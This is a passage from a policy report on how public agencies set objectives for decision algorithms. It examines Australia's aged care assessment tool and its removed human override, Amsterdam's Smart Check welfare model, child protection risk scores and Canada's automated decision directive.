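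The same commentary, written by academics, questions the target. Ideally, the designers would have followed a large number of older people and recorded how much care led to good results. According to the commentary, experts instead used the answers to estimate how much support someone would need, and the algorithm builds on those estimates. The assessment also combines 11 existing clinical tests, each with its own error rate. If three tests matter for a person and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 73% of the time. Not every error would change the level, though, and some would cancel out.

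Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports an example that Senator David Pocock gave Parliament in June 2026. A man with badly impaired sight could reach the toilet because he knew his house, but could not see dirt or tell his medicines apart. The algorithm gave him level two, and Pocock said that any experienced clinician would have chosen level four. The man's daughter used up her long service leave to look after him. The objective includes poor eyesight as a compounding factor, so if the account is right, either it carried too little weight or the answers described it badly.

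### Why the government removed the override

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department's early guidance had promised assessors an override. Rintoul traces its removal to a decision in the 2024–25 Budget. The edition of the manual for 1 November 2025, when the new Aged Care Act took effect, limited overrides to a few purposes, such as recommending residential care, end-of-life care or a short course of restorative care. An assessor may not move someone from level five to level six.

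The department argues that the Aged Care Rules 2025 set exact criteria for each level, so approving any other level would be unlawful. This is a sound reason for an individual assessor to follow the Rules, but a weak justification for the policy, because the government wrote them.

The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has a better policy argument, which is that people with similar needs should receive similar funding, regardless of their assessor's views. This implies that assessors had been using their discretion in ways that sent money to the wrong people. That is quite plausible, since a family that argues well may get more from a sympathetic assessor than a widow who insists she is managing. But the manual's explanation of the algorithm gives no estimate of how often this happened. The department could have estimated it by sending two assessors separately to the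 same few hundred people and comparing their decisions.

The algorithm also guarantees consistency only between people with the same answers. Assessors still have to judge how well a person walks or how exhausted a carer is, and two assessors may judge differently, so their quality still matters. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman later found the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications.

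### What the trials tested

The department has defended the tool by citing 22,000 trial assessments in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it used to refine the algorithm. Neither figure shows that the final levels were right.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the 2023 trial in a document that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The consultants examined the data but not the model built from them. They noted that assessors had made very little use of the cognition tests during the first half of the trial. They mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding decisions for a time without determining them, and they called such a period prudent. Their remit did not include whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

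In June 2026 senators asked whether outside clinicians had compared the algorithm's results with their own judgement of what people needed. The department's secretary, Blair Comley, could not confirm that they had independently validated the final version. According to Rintoul, he said there was "a very significant line of sight" between the versions tested and the one in use, and that evaluators increasingly check each step of a design rather than the finished product. Checking each step is useful, but it can't show whether level two is enough for a man who cannot see his medicines.

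### What the requests for review show

An older person who disagrees with a level can ask the department to reconsider it within 28 days. People made 989 requests between November 2025 and mid-2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. Liao reports the results of the 606 that the department had closed by early June.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those closed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
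| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 | 11% |

When a request ended with the decision either affirmed or changed, the department changed it 59% of the time. This is not the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result, and 989 requests are few compared with the 200,000 or more assessments completed in a year. But many people with wrong results never ask, especially if they are frail or do not know why they were given their level.

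A changed decision also does not necessarily mean that a reviewer overruled the algorithm. The Rules set the criteria for each level and presumably bind the reviewer too, so many of the changes may have come from correcting the answers. The same restriction applies to a correction process that the department introduced on 29 June 2026, which allows a completed assessment to go back to the assessor once, and to an "escalation pathway" for complex cases. Liao says that assessors using the pathway may alter the answers they entered, but the algorithm still sets the level.

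An assessor who thinks a level is too low can therefore change it only by changing the answers. That is right if an answer was wrong, but if every answer was accurate, a kind assessor may be tempted to exaggerate. Exaggerating would hide the disagreement and make the data the department needs to improve the algorithm less accurate.

### The Ombudsman's report and the government's response

In a report of 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He noted that the department's trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He also doubted that the department understood the legal framework it had created, Orange City Life reports.

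The investigation did not test the algorithm's clinical validity, so it did not establish whether the levels were right or how often people received a wrong one. Anderson said that many outcomes had been inappropriate, based on complaints and other evidence rather than a clinical comparison. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). Such a case can show that the rules produce a bad result for somebody, but not how many people are in the same position.

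Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". In an internal email of October 2025, among the documents from the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, an official had written that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The official also wrote that the Rules set out only the first two stages of the calculation and leave out the equations for the compounding factors. Both descriptions are fair, because the department could read the formula but the public could read only part of it. The department published more about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use this to reproduce a result.

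The Ombudsman recommended changing the law to let the officials who approve assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation. Ministers have instead promised a route for reviewing exceptional cases, which EconoTimes says should open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of that year.

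*Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, published by Head Topics, reports that a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in an interim report in November 2026, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithm. Labor senators, whose party is in government, reserved their position until the final report, due in November 2027. The opposition already had a bill before Parliament to restore the override. *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a campaign petition, claims that the Senate has passed this bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house.

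The government has been more willing to amend the rules than to let people depart from them. In June 2026, after the tool had repeatedly failed to account for how fast motor neurone disease progresses, ministers created a priority pathway for people who have it. The pathway helps everyone with that diagnosis at once and treats them alike, but someone with a rarer disease that progresses just as quickly still needs either another amendment or an assessor with the power to depart from the rules.

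### Child protection workers and risk scores

American child protection offers better evidence on whether assessors would use such a power well. When someone reports a child at risk, staff have to decide, often from a short description, whether to send an investigator. Several agencies give them a score that predicts the child's risk from public records.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether a court will remove the child from home. The highest scores require an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception. After the launch, a technical fault gave some calls the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to workers. They found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even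 when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The fault was an accident, not a randomised experiment, but it allows a fairly clean comparison because the workers did not know which scores it had affected. They could also weigh the score against what the caller said and what the family's records showed. A fully automated system would have acted on the wrong scores.

However, these wrong scores came from a software fault, and a specification error may be harder to catch. A worker who knows the family's history can notice that a score of 3 looks absurd. She is less likely to notice that removal from home is a poor proxy for harm, especially if she and her colleagues have always thought about risk that way.

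Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) address that problem more directly in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They analysed four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed the workers. If the agency had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20%. With the workers' decisions, it was 9%. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what the algorithm could not take into account. This suggests that people can make up for some of what a score omits, although a narrower gap does not by itself prove that the right children were investigated.

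Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a trial that randomly determined whether teams of child protection workers saw the risk score for each report. Children fared better, as measured by injuries in hospital records, when the team had seen the score. Teams with the tool got better at picking out the children in danger among those with similar scores, so the improvement did not come from simply obeying the score. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score helped them concentrate on the details of the allegation.

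The trial's results are encouraging about people and algorithms working together, but it compared workers who had a score with workers who had none. The question in Australia is whether to add human judgement to a system that already decides alone, and testing that would require a group of cases decided without human involvement. Injuries serious enough for hospital care are also rare, so any estimate of the effect is imprecise. The American workers also had the authority to disagree with the algorithm, which Australian assessors lack.

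### Does requiring oversight make bad systems respectable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that an official may disregard the software, and others require the official's contribution to be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can supervise algorithms effectively. Green reviews experiments and field studies and concludes that people mostly can't, because they fail to recognise bad advice and often make decisions worse or more biased when they depart from good advice.

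If he is right, a requirement for human oversight fails and also lets an agency adopt an algorithm without having to justify it, on the grounds that a person will catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency can blame the official who approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier called people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system they have little control over.

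Green therefore proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its staff can supervise it as expected. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

In the child protection studies, ordinary staff working under ordinary pressure departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones. Green's conclusion about people in general therefore seems too strong. He is still right to ask for evidence in each setting, because call workers with access to family records are not typical reviewers.

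Another reply is that reviewers do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list other purposes, such as explaining a decision, treating the person with dignity and slowing a process down. They argue that lawmakers should choose which purpose they want a reviewer to serve and design the job to suit it. An assessor who can't make a level more accurate may still be worth having because they listen to the person. But serving such a purpose can also conceal Green's problem, since a considerate explanation doesn't correct a wrong level.

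Australia's experience doesn't fit either side's argument well. Removing the human override did not lead the government to prove that the algorithm worked, so a false sense of security about oversight can't be the only reason agencies adopt untested systems. Removing it didn't free staff from blame either. If the algorithm can't be wrong under the Rules, any error must officially be the assessor's. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing tells assessors that the accuracy of the result depends on the information they enter, and gives them wording for explaining it to families.

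### What an override costs

Letting assessors override results in aged care would probably take little time. If they wanted to depart from 5% of 200,000 results a year, and each case took a second clinician an hour, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, or the work of about six full-time staff. Only the disputed cases would need the extra hour, but it would delay people who have already waited. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports an average wait of 53.5 days for an assessment in October 2025.

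The financial cost could be larger. Assessors meet the people they assess, so they might mostly raise levels. If they moved 5% of the 390,000 people on ongoing packages up one level, at an average of A$10,000 each, the government would spend another A$195 million a year. At an invented average of A$30,000 a package, that would pay for 6,500 of the more than 106,000 people who were waiting for their approved level of help in June 2026. With a fixed budget, this is a real objection, though it is weaker when money goes unspent. According to Head Topics, an MP told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year.

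Overrides would also make decisions somewhat less consistent. Whether that loss is justified depends on who is right when the assessor and the algorithm disagree. If assessors are right in 7,000 of the 10,000 disputed cases and the algorithm is right in the other 3,000, overrides correct 4,000 more levels than they make wrong. If assessors are right in only 4,000, overrides introduce more errors than they correct. The department could estimate how often assessors are right by giving a random sample of 200 disputed cases to clinicians who do not know which level came from which source. If the clinicians agreed with the assessors in 70% of these cases, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

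Human override works best when the specification omits facts that vary from person to person and that an assessor can easily see in person, such as a man finding his way around his house by memory. It works poorly when an error affects every case in the same way. If the algorithm gave eyesight too little weight, thousands of assessors would each have to notice and correct the same mistake, and clients whose assessors missed it would be worse off than their neighbours. Changing the weight would correct every case, but only if somebody learned of the problem.

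A record of overrides, with a reason for each, can help reveal faults in the specification. If 3,000 of 10,000 overrides in a year cited poor eyesight, the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing would know which weight to examine first. The department has tracked use of the override button since November 2025, but it does so as part of managing its contracts with assessment organisations, to find staff who use the button when the guidance says they should not.

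## Can an agency specify its objective better and keep the savings?

An agency that finds a fault in its specification, whether from a record of overrides or a lost court case, must still decide how to rewrite it and how much to spend on the correction. Some corrections cost nothing to run, and a few bring in more money, as better targets did in the tax audit simulations. Others reduce the agency's savings but give the public something it values. Officials can only tell these apart by comparing the options.

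### Free improvements and paid ones

Suppose the permit office can pay the hydrologist £120 per application to check the plans for some of the 500 applications it receives each year for sites near the stream. The county estimates how much silt would reach the water under five options.

| Option | Checks a year | Net saving | Silt reaching the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | £350,000 | 100 tonnes |
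| Plots picked at random | 100 | £338,000 | 86 tonnes |
| The steepest plots | 100 | £338,000 | 40 tonnes |
| The steeper half | 250 | £320,000 | 33 tonnes |
| Every plot near the stream | 500 | £290,000 | 30 tonnes |

An option is on the frontier if no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Random checks are not on it, because checking the steepest plots costs the same and keeps out far more silt. If the county was already paying for random checks and has the slopes on file, it can switch at no extra cost. The other four options are on the frontier, so any switch among them that improves one objective worsens another.

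The cost of keeping each tonne of silt out of the stream rises steeply as checks are added. Checking the 100 steepest plots costs £200 a tonne, the next 150 checks cost about £2,600 a tonne, and the last 250 cost £10,000 a tonne. The first 100 checks provide most of the protection for £12,000 a year, but an official who had seen only the first and last rows might have concluded that protecting the stream costs £60,000 a year.

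In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues argue that choosing the target is often a policy decision that developers should not make alone. An agency could put a money value on every objective and add them up, but people disagree about such values. A frontier lets officials see the consequences before anyone sets those values. A points formula such as the Environmental Benefits Index instead fixes the weights first, and the result follows from them.

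The main expense is estimating the second column of results, because the county would have to sample the water and model the runoff. That could easily cost more than the first year's checks. A frontier also includes only the objectives somebody thought to list, and it becomes hard to read with five or six of them.

### Boston's buses and school bells

Boston's public schools tried both kinds of improvement in 2017, with help from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the work. The researchers first designed bus routes for the existing school timetable. Their software worked out several possible sets of routes for each school, then chose the combination that needed the fewest buses when each bus could serve one school after another. The district took 50 buses off the road and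 saved $5 million a year, and the researchers report that service to pupils did not get worse.

The second task was to choose new start times, which involved competing objectives. Teenagers benefit from starting later, young children should not get home in the dark, and buses are cheaper when schools start at different times. The researchers built a tool that let the district explore combinations of these aims. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy on start times. The district then published a timetable that would have changed the start times of most schools, with some elementary schools starting at 7:15 in the morning. Parents protested, and the district withdrew the timetable before the end of the month.

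Both results fit the frontier. The old routes were wasteful, so the district could save money without making pupils worse off. The new timetable moved benefits from some families to others. The change itself was also disruptive, because parents had arranged jobs and childcare around the old times, and a timetable that is better on average can still upset thousands of these arrangements at once. A limit on how far any school's start time could move in one year would have accounted for this disruption in the objective, but it would also have slowed progress on teenagers' sleep.

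In *Wired* in 2018, Joi Ito pointed to the counter-argument that the old timetable had itself favoured white and better-off families. If so, withdrawing the plan protected those who were already doing well. A limit on change has the same drawback, since it favours whatever arrangement came first.

### Asking people for the weights

Someone has to choose a point on the frontier, and asking the people affected can inform that choice. The usual method is to offer them pairs of options and work out the weights from their answers. The county might ask 200 residents, half of them recent applicants and half neighbours of past building works, to choose between an office that decides in 15 days and wrongly refuses six applicants in 100, and one that takes 20 days and wrongly refuses four. It can then vary the numbers until a person is indifferent between the two. Someone indifferent between the original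 options treats one wrongful refusal per 100 applicants as equal to two and a half extra days of waiting.

The survey would cost the county only £25,000, including £50 for each person's time and £15,000 to run it. This is a one-off cost of about a fourteenth of one year's net saving. But if applicants put the figure at four days and neighbours put it at one, the average of two and a half matches neither group's view, and elected councillors still have to decide whose view should count for more.

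People may also support an aim in general but object once they see how it would affect them, as happened in Boston after the committee's vote. So surveys should show respondents actual cases, such as the decisions each set of weights would have produced for their own street.

A survey of weights also assumes that people accept the system. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, objected to scoring welfare applicants at all, an objection that a survey of weights could not have recorded. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which benefit recipients largely rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions, and a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in the design. That is sensible, but the small effect of a right of appeal does not show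 that consulting people earlier would raise trust more.

### Silent running and staged rollout

In silent running, an agency runs the new system on real cases but still decides every case by the old process. Staff then compare the two sets of results and investigate a sample of the cases where the results differ. The sample must include cases the new system would have passed, to show what it misses.

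The method takes time as well as staff. Running the software silently for six months would have cost the permit office £175,000 in lost net savings, plus £60,000 to recheck 1,000 decisions at £60 each. But the software adds 400 wrongful refusals a year, each with a whole cost of £1,000. If the trial had let the county prevent half of them, it would have paid for itself in about 14 months.

Silent running can't show how people will react. A builder, for example, has no reason to split an application to beat a formula that isn't deciding cases. Silent running also can't test the letters, telephone lines and appeals that surround the decision, and these caused much of the trouble in HMRC's Child Benefit scheme.

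The agency needs a staged rollout, in which the system decides a small share of cases, then a larger one. The agency should write a stopping rule for each stage beforehand, when nobody has a stake in defending the launch. Suppose a county considers it tolerable for 10% of refusals to be wrong, but unacceptable for 20% to be. It rechecks the first 200 refusals, at a cost of £12,000, and pauses the rollout if more than 30 are wrong. This rule has about a 1% chance of pausing the rollout needlessly if the true error rate is 10%, and about a 95% chance of pausing it if the rate is 20%.

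With a smaller sample, the agency would save money but miss more bad systems or stop more good ones. The rule must also cover harm to each group that matters, which requires a large enough sample of each. This can be difficult, as Amsterdam's welfare model shows.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose which applications to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a higher share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's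 High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The objective was therefore broader than most, and the safeguards were unusually thorough. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. Staff could see how each characteristic affected the score. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights, and training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. When the model flagged an application, one official checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

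The target was weaker. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement. Over half of the training cases had this label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants.

The city also had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and how the two groups compare depends on the measure used.

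| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those needing no investigation who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no realistic model can equalise all four measures. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

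Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This silent run revealed the bias against foreigners, while a check of the city's own caseworkers found the opposite bias in the old process. The team then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigating and more to their Western counterparts. On the old data, the gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, at least in how often the model flagged people who needed no investigation.

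In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on about 1,600 live applications. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, silent run | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, old data | About equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

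The reversal may be partly chance. Suppose the applicants included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A gap of 22% would then mean it wrongly flagged about 98 of the women, and a difference that large would arise fairly often even if the model treated both sexes alike. The true numbers may have been different, but the city's evaluation also found the bias analysis inconclusive, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform.

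Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025) report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that investigations increased and that the model was no better than a person at finding the right cases. According to the city's evaluation, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports suspects the city set the cut-off too low, an error the city could easily have corrected. It found the new bias harder to explain.

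In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had recommended stopping because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the model was needed. The city council agreed in April 2024.

A pilot of 1,600 cases cannot provide certainty, and the old process did not meet that standard either. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. A better rule would have specified the largest gap between groups that the city would accept and the number of cases needed to measure it. The datasets the city shared with Lighthouse Reports also include no second silent run, on new applications, after the reweighting. Such a run might have revealed the reversal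 before anyone was investigated because of it.

Still, the safeguards limited the damage. The city gave up its expected savings and years of work, but it stopped after a few months, while Robodebt ran for over four years. The Participation Council had reached the same conclusion in March 2022 at almost no cost, arguing that the intrusion was out of proportion to the problem because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

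### Better predictions or more staff?

An agency that wants to find more of the people it is looking for can improve its predictions or examine more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, work out when each is the better use of money. Their measure of success is the share of the worst-off whom the agency finds. They compare two steps of equal size, such as screening another 1% of the population and explaining another 1% of the variation in outcomes, and define

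prediction-access ratio = gain from screening more people / gain from predicting better.

If the ratio is 2, the agency should screen more people unless doing so costs more than twice as much as improving the prediction.

In one mathematical model, better prediction is most valuable when the existing system explains almost nothing or almost everything. Most real systems fall in between, where expanding capacity usually helps more than an equal-sized improvement in prediction, particularly when the agency can screen fewer people than need help. Replacing guesswork with a rough prediction is therefore valuable, but later refinements often are not.

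The researchers tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model predicted how long each person would stay unemployed and explained 15% of the variation, which is typical for such systems. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, which Germany defines as long-term unemployment. The table applies the results to an imaginary office with 10,000 jobseekers, 1,500 of whom will be out of work for more than a year.

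| Jobseekers screened | Long-term unemployed found | Found per 100 extra screenings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 420 (28%) | 42 |
| 2,500 | 840 (56%) | 28 |
| 4,000 | 1,125 (75%) | 19 |

Screening at random would find 15 people who need help per 100 screened, so the model helps. But an office with places for only 1,500 people could not find more than half of the 1,500 who need help, however carefully its staff read the scores.

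A four-level decision tree, small enough to print on a single sheet, also found only 1–8% fewer of the long-term unemployed than a complex model did. An office could make up the difference by screening a few more people, and caseworkers could explain the tree's result to a jobseeker. In this case, a clearer specification would add very little to the office's costs.

The calculation assumes that screening somebody who doesn't need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of training, but not for a fraud investigation or a suspended payment, where extra capacity also means extra wrongful decisions. The calculation also counts people found rather than people helped, and it takes the target as given, so an agency with a bad target would use its extra capacity to find more of the wrong people.

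When capacity is very scarce, the way an agency ranks people also matters. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares a strict ranking, which serves the first group completely before the next gets anything, with a weighted rule that gives each group a fixed share. Its example uses the shelter population of a large North American city, where housing is available for 5%, or 468 people. If families come first, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others get housing, because refugees are more often in families. The gap is only about one percentage point, but refugees are 26% more likely to get housing. If families get 70% of the places and single adults 30%, refugees' advantage falls to 13%.

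Moon and Guha argue that officials tend to look at the first kind of gap while people waiting for a home feel the second, which is a good reason to report both. But both rules house 468 people, and the weighted rule moves about 140 of those places from families to single adults. Whether that is right depends on who needs housing most, which the example does not measure.

### Language models that write the rules

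Writing a specification takes lawyers and programmers a long time, so agencies have begun to ask whether language models can do it, for example by turning a statute into code. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, tested this on American food assistance and Medicaid rules. The models did better when given the policy text and a detailed template, and when the logic was simple. The study concluded that people must review the output.

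Asking a model to apply the rules itself, case by case, is riskier. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), Bock and colleagues gave leading models the information for a set of simplified American tax returns, and the models calculated fewer than a third correctly. Models have improved a great deal since, so that figure is a poor guide to what they can do now. But code still has an advantage, however good the model is, because an agency can check it once and get the same answer for every identical case.

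The check matters because small error rates add up, as with the combined tests in the aged care assessment. If a model has an independent 99% chance of coding each of 40 conditions correctly, it has only a 67% chance of getting the whole rule right. An agency can test the code on invented cases for which its lawyers have already written the answers. If the code gets all the answers right in a test of 200 varied cases, the agency can be fairly confident that the error rate on similar cases is below 1.5%. With 10,000 applications a year, that could still mean 150 wrong decisions, so the lawyers should write extra cases for rare situations and for every clause that gives an official discretion. The agency also needs to repeat the test whenever the law changes.

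Agencies can also use AI to draft regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini model. According to meeting notes ProPublica obtained, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that they did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one, and wanted "good enough". *The Washington Post* had reported in July 2025 that DOGE was using an AI tool to pick federal regulations to abolish, and that an employee at the housing department said the tool had misread the law in places.

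These reports are evidence of officials' priorities, but they don't establish how many mistakes reached a final rule. Staff may have caught them, and federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect. But drafting is a small part of the cost of a regulation that governs thousands of decisions. If a model saves a lawyer three weeks and an ambiguous sentence leads 500 people to appeal, at £200 each, the agency spends £100,000 on appeals.

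### Systems that redesign may not cure

The methods so far all assume that a better specification exists. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, doubt this for a large class of systems. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then using that prediction to make decisions about them. This covers bail scores and predictions of school dropout, but not Robodebt, which applied a fixed rule. Smart Check is a borderline case because it learned from officials' past judgements of applications instead of later events.

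Wang and colleagues raise seven objections and argue that none has a purely technical cure.

| Objection | Why redesign helps only partly |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Learning what a decision does to people takes further data, often from experiments that last years |
| The target differs from what matters | Developers can rarely observe the thing that matters |
| The people scored differ from those in the training data | Agencies often have records only of people they dealt with before |
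| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Some depend on events that have not happened yet |
| Errors fall unevenly on different groups | Equalising one kind of error can unbalance another |
| People can't contest the result | Explanations and appeals need staff, which uses up the savings |
| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | Those who know how the system works gain an unfair advantage |

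The sixth objection, which bears most directly on savings, is that an agency can make a system fairer by paying people to explain and correct its decisions, but the system was attractive because it needed fewer people. Wang and colleagues examined eight consequential systems, including tools for bail, hiring and child protection, and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless the developers and the agency can show otherwise, and offer 27 questions for them to answer first.

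The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Many of the entries rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, sometimes from a similar system rather than the one described. The objections to a system are also easier to establish than the size of the harm, and an imperfect proxy can still be far better than what it replaced.

The best reply is that the alternatives have most of the same faults. Caseworkers also make predictions, use proxies and treat groups unequally, as they did in Amsterdam, and their reasoning is harder to inspect than a formula. In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues accept many of the objections but propose different models. An agency can rank jobseekers by the estimated effect of a course instead of by risk. It can also write several objectives into the model and discuss the trade-offs openly with the people concerned.

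That reply answers the first objection well but hardly addresses the sixth. Estimating effects also requires a trial or good records of who received help before, and many agencies have neither. Wang and colleagues recommend some of these repairs, but point out that each one makes the system less like the cheap, ready-made prediction that agencies wanted to buy. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a repaired system is still the same kind of system. The practical difference is who has to prove what. It seems right to require more proof from an agency that wants to stop somebody's income than from one that wants to offer a training course, and Wang and colleagues agree that the standard should rise with the severity of the consequences.

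They also suggest partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has a chance. With a lottery, the agency doesn't claim to know more than the data can show, and it can gather the missing evidence about effects. For example, an agency with 100 places on a course could give 80 to the jobseekers with the highest scores and draw the other 20 at random from the next 200. The draw costs almost nothing, and after a few rounds the agency can compare winners with losers to find out whether the course helps them.

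## What do laws and contracts require of those who set the objective?

Agencies can compare targets, test a system without acting on its outputs and survey people about the weights, but few governments require them to. Most rules on automated decisions cover the data, the accuracy of the results and what the agency must publish, but few require anyone to justify the target or list what the objective leaves out. A contract can have more influence than these rules, because a supplier paid by formula has an incentive to pursue whatever the formula rewards, even when that conflicts with its instructions.

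### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions. It covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, so a department that uses a simple formula must still comply.

Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the share of points scored determines which of four levels the system falls into. The table shows some of the requirements for each level in the directive's 2023 text.

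| Level | Share of points | Who makes the final decision | Staff training | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Software may decide alone | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Software may decide alone | Written documentation | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | A person | Documentation and courses | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | A person | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

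At Level II and above, outside experts must also review the system, and the department must publish their findings or a summary. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

A further 41 questions award points for precautions in consultation, data quality, fair procedure and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of these points can take 15% off its risk score. Suppose the permit office were a Canadian federal agency and scored 90 risk points, or 53%. It would be at Level III, where a planner would have to make every final decision. The 15% reduction would lower its score to 76.5, or 45%, and the software could again refuse permits by itself. The office could earn nearly all the precaution points even if its software predicted complaints instead of harm.

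The assessment covers the sustainability of ecosystems as well as people's rights, health and economic interests. This is unusual, and it would at least make the permit office consider the stream. But the impact questions are worth only 52 points in total, fewer than the 55 for data. The worst possible answers to all of them would by themselves produce a score of 31%, which is Level II. Departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a county that had never sampled its stream would score no higher on that question than one that had sampled it and found no damage.

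A high score changes who signs the decision and who reviews the system, but it does not change the formula. A planner at Level III could still approve works beside the stream using the same two terms.

Other parts of the directive relate more directly to the objective. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, monitor results for unintended effects and for compliance with the programme's legislation, and publish how well the system meets the programme's aims. If a supplier owns the software, the government must keep the right to test it. None of these rules requires a department to explain why it chose one target over another, though a good reviewer could ask.

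### The EU's AI Act

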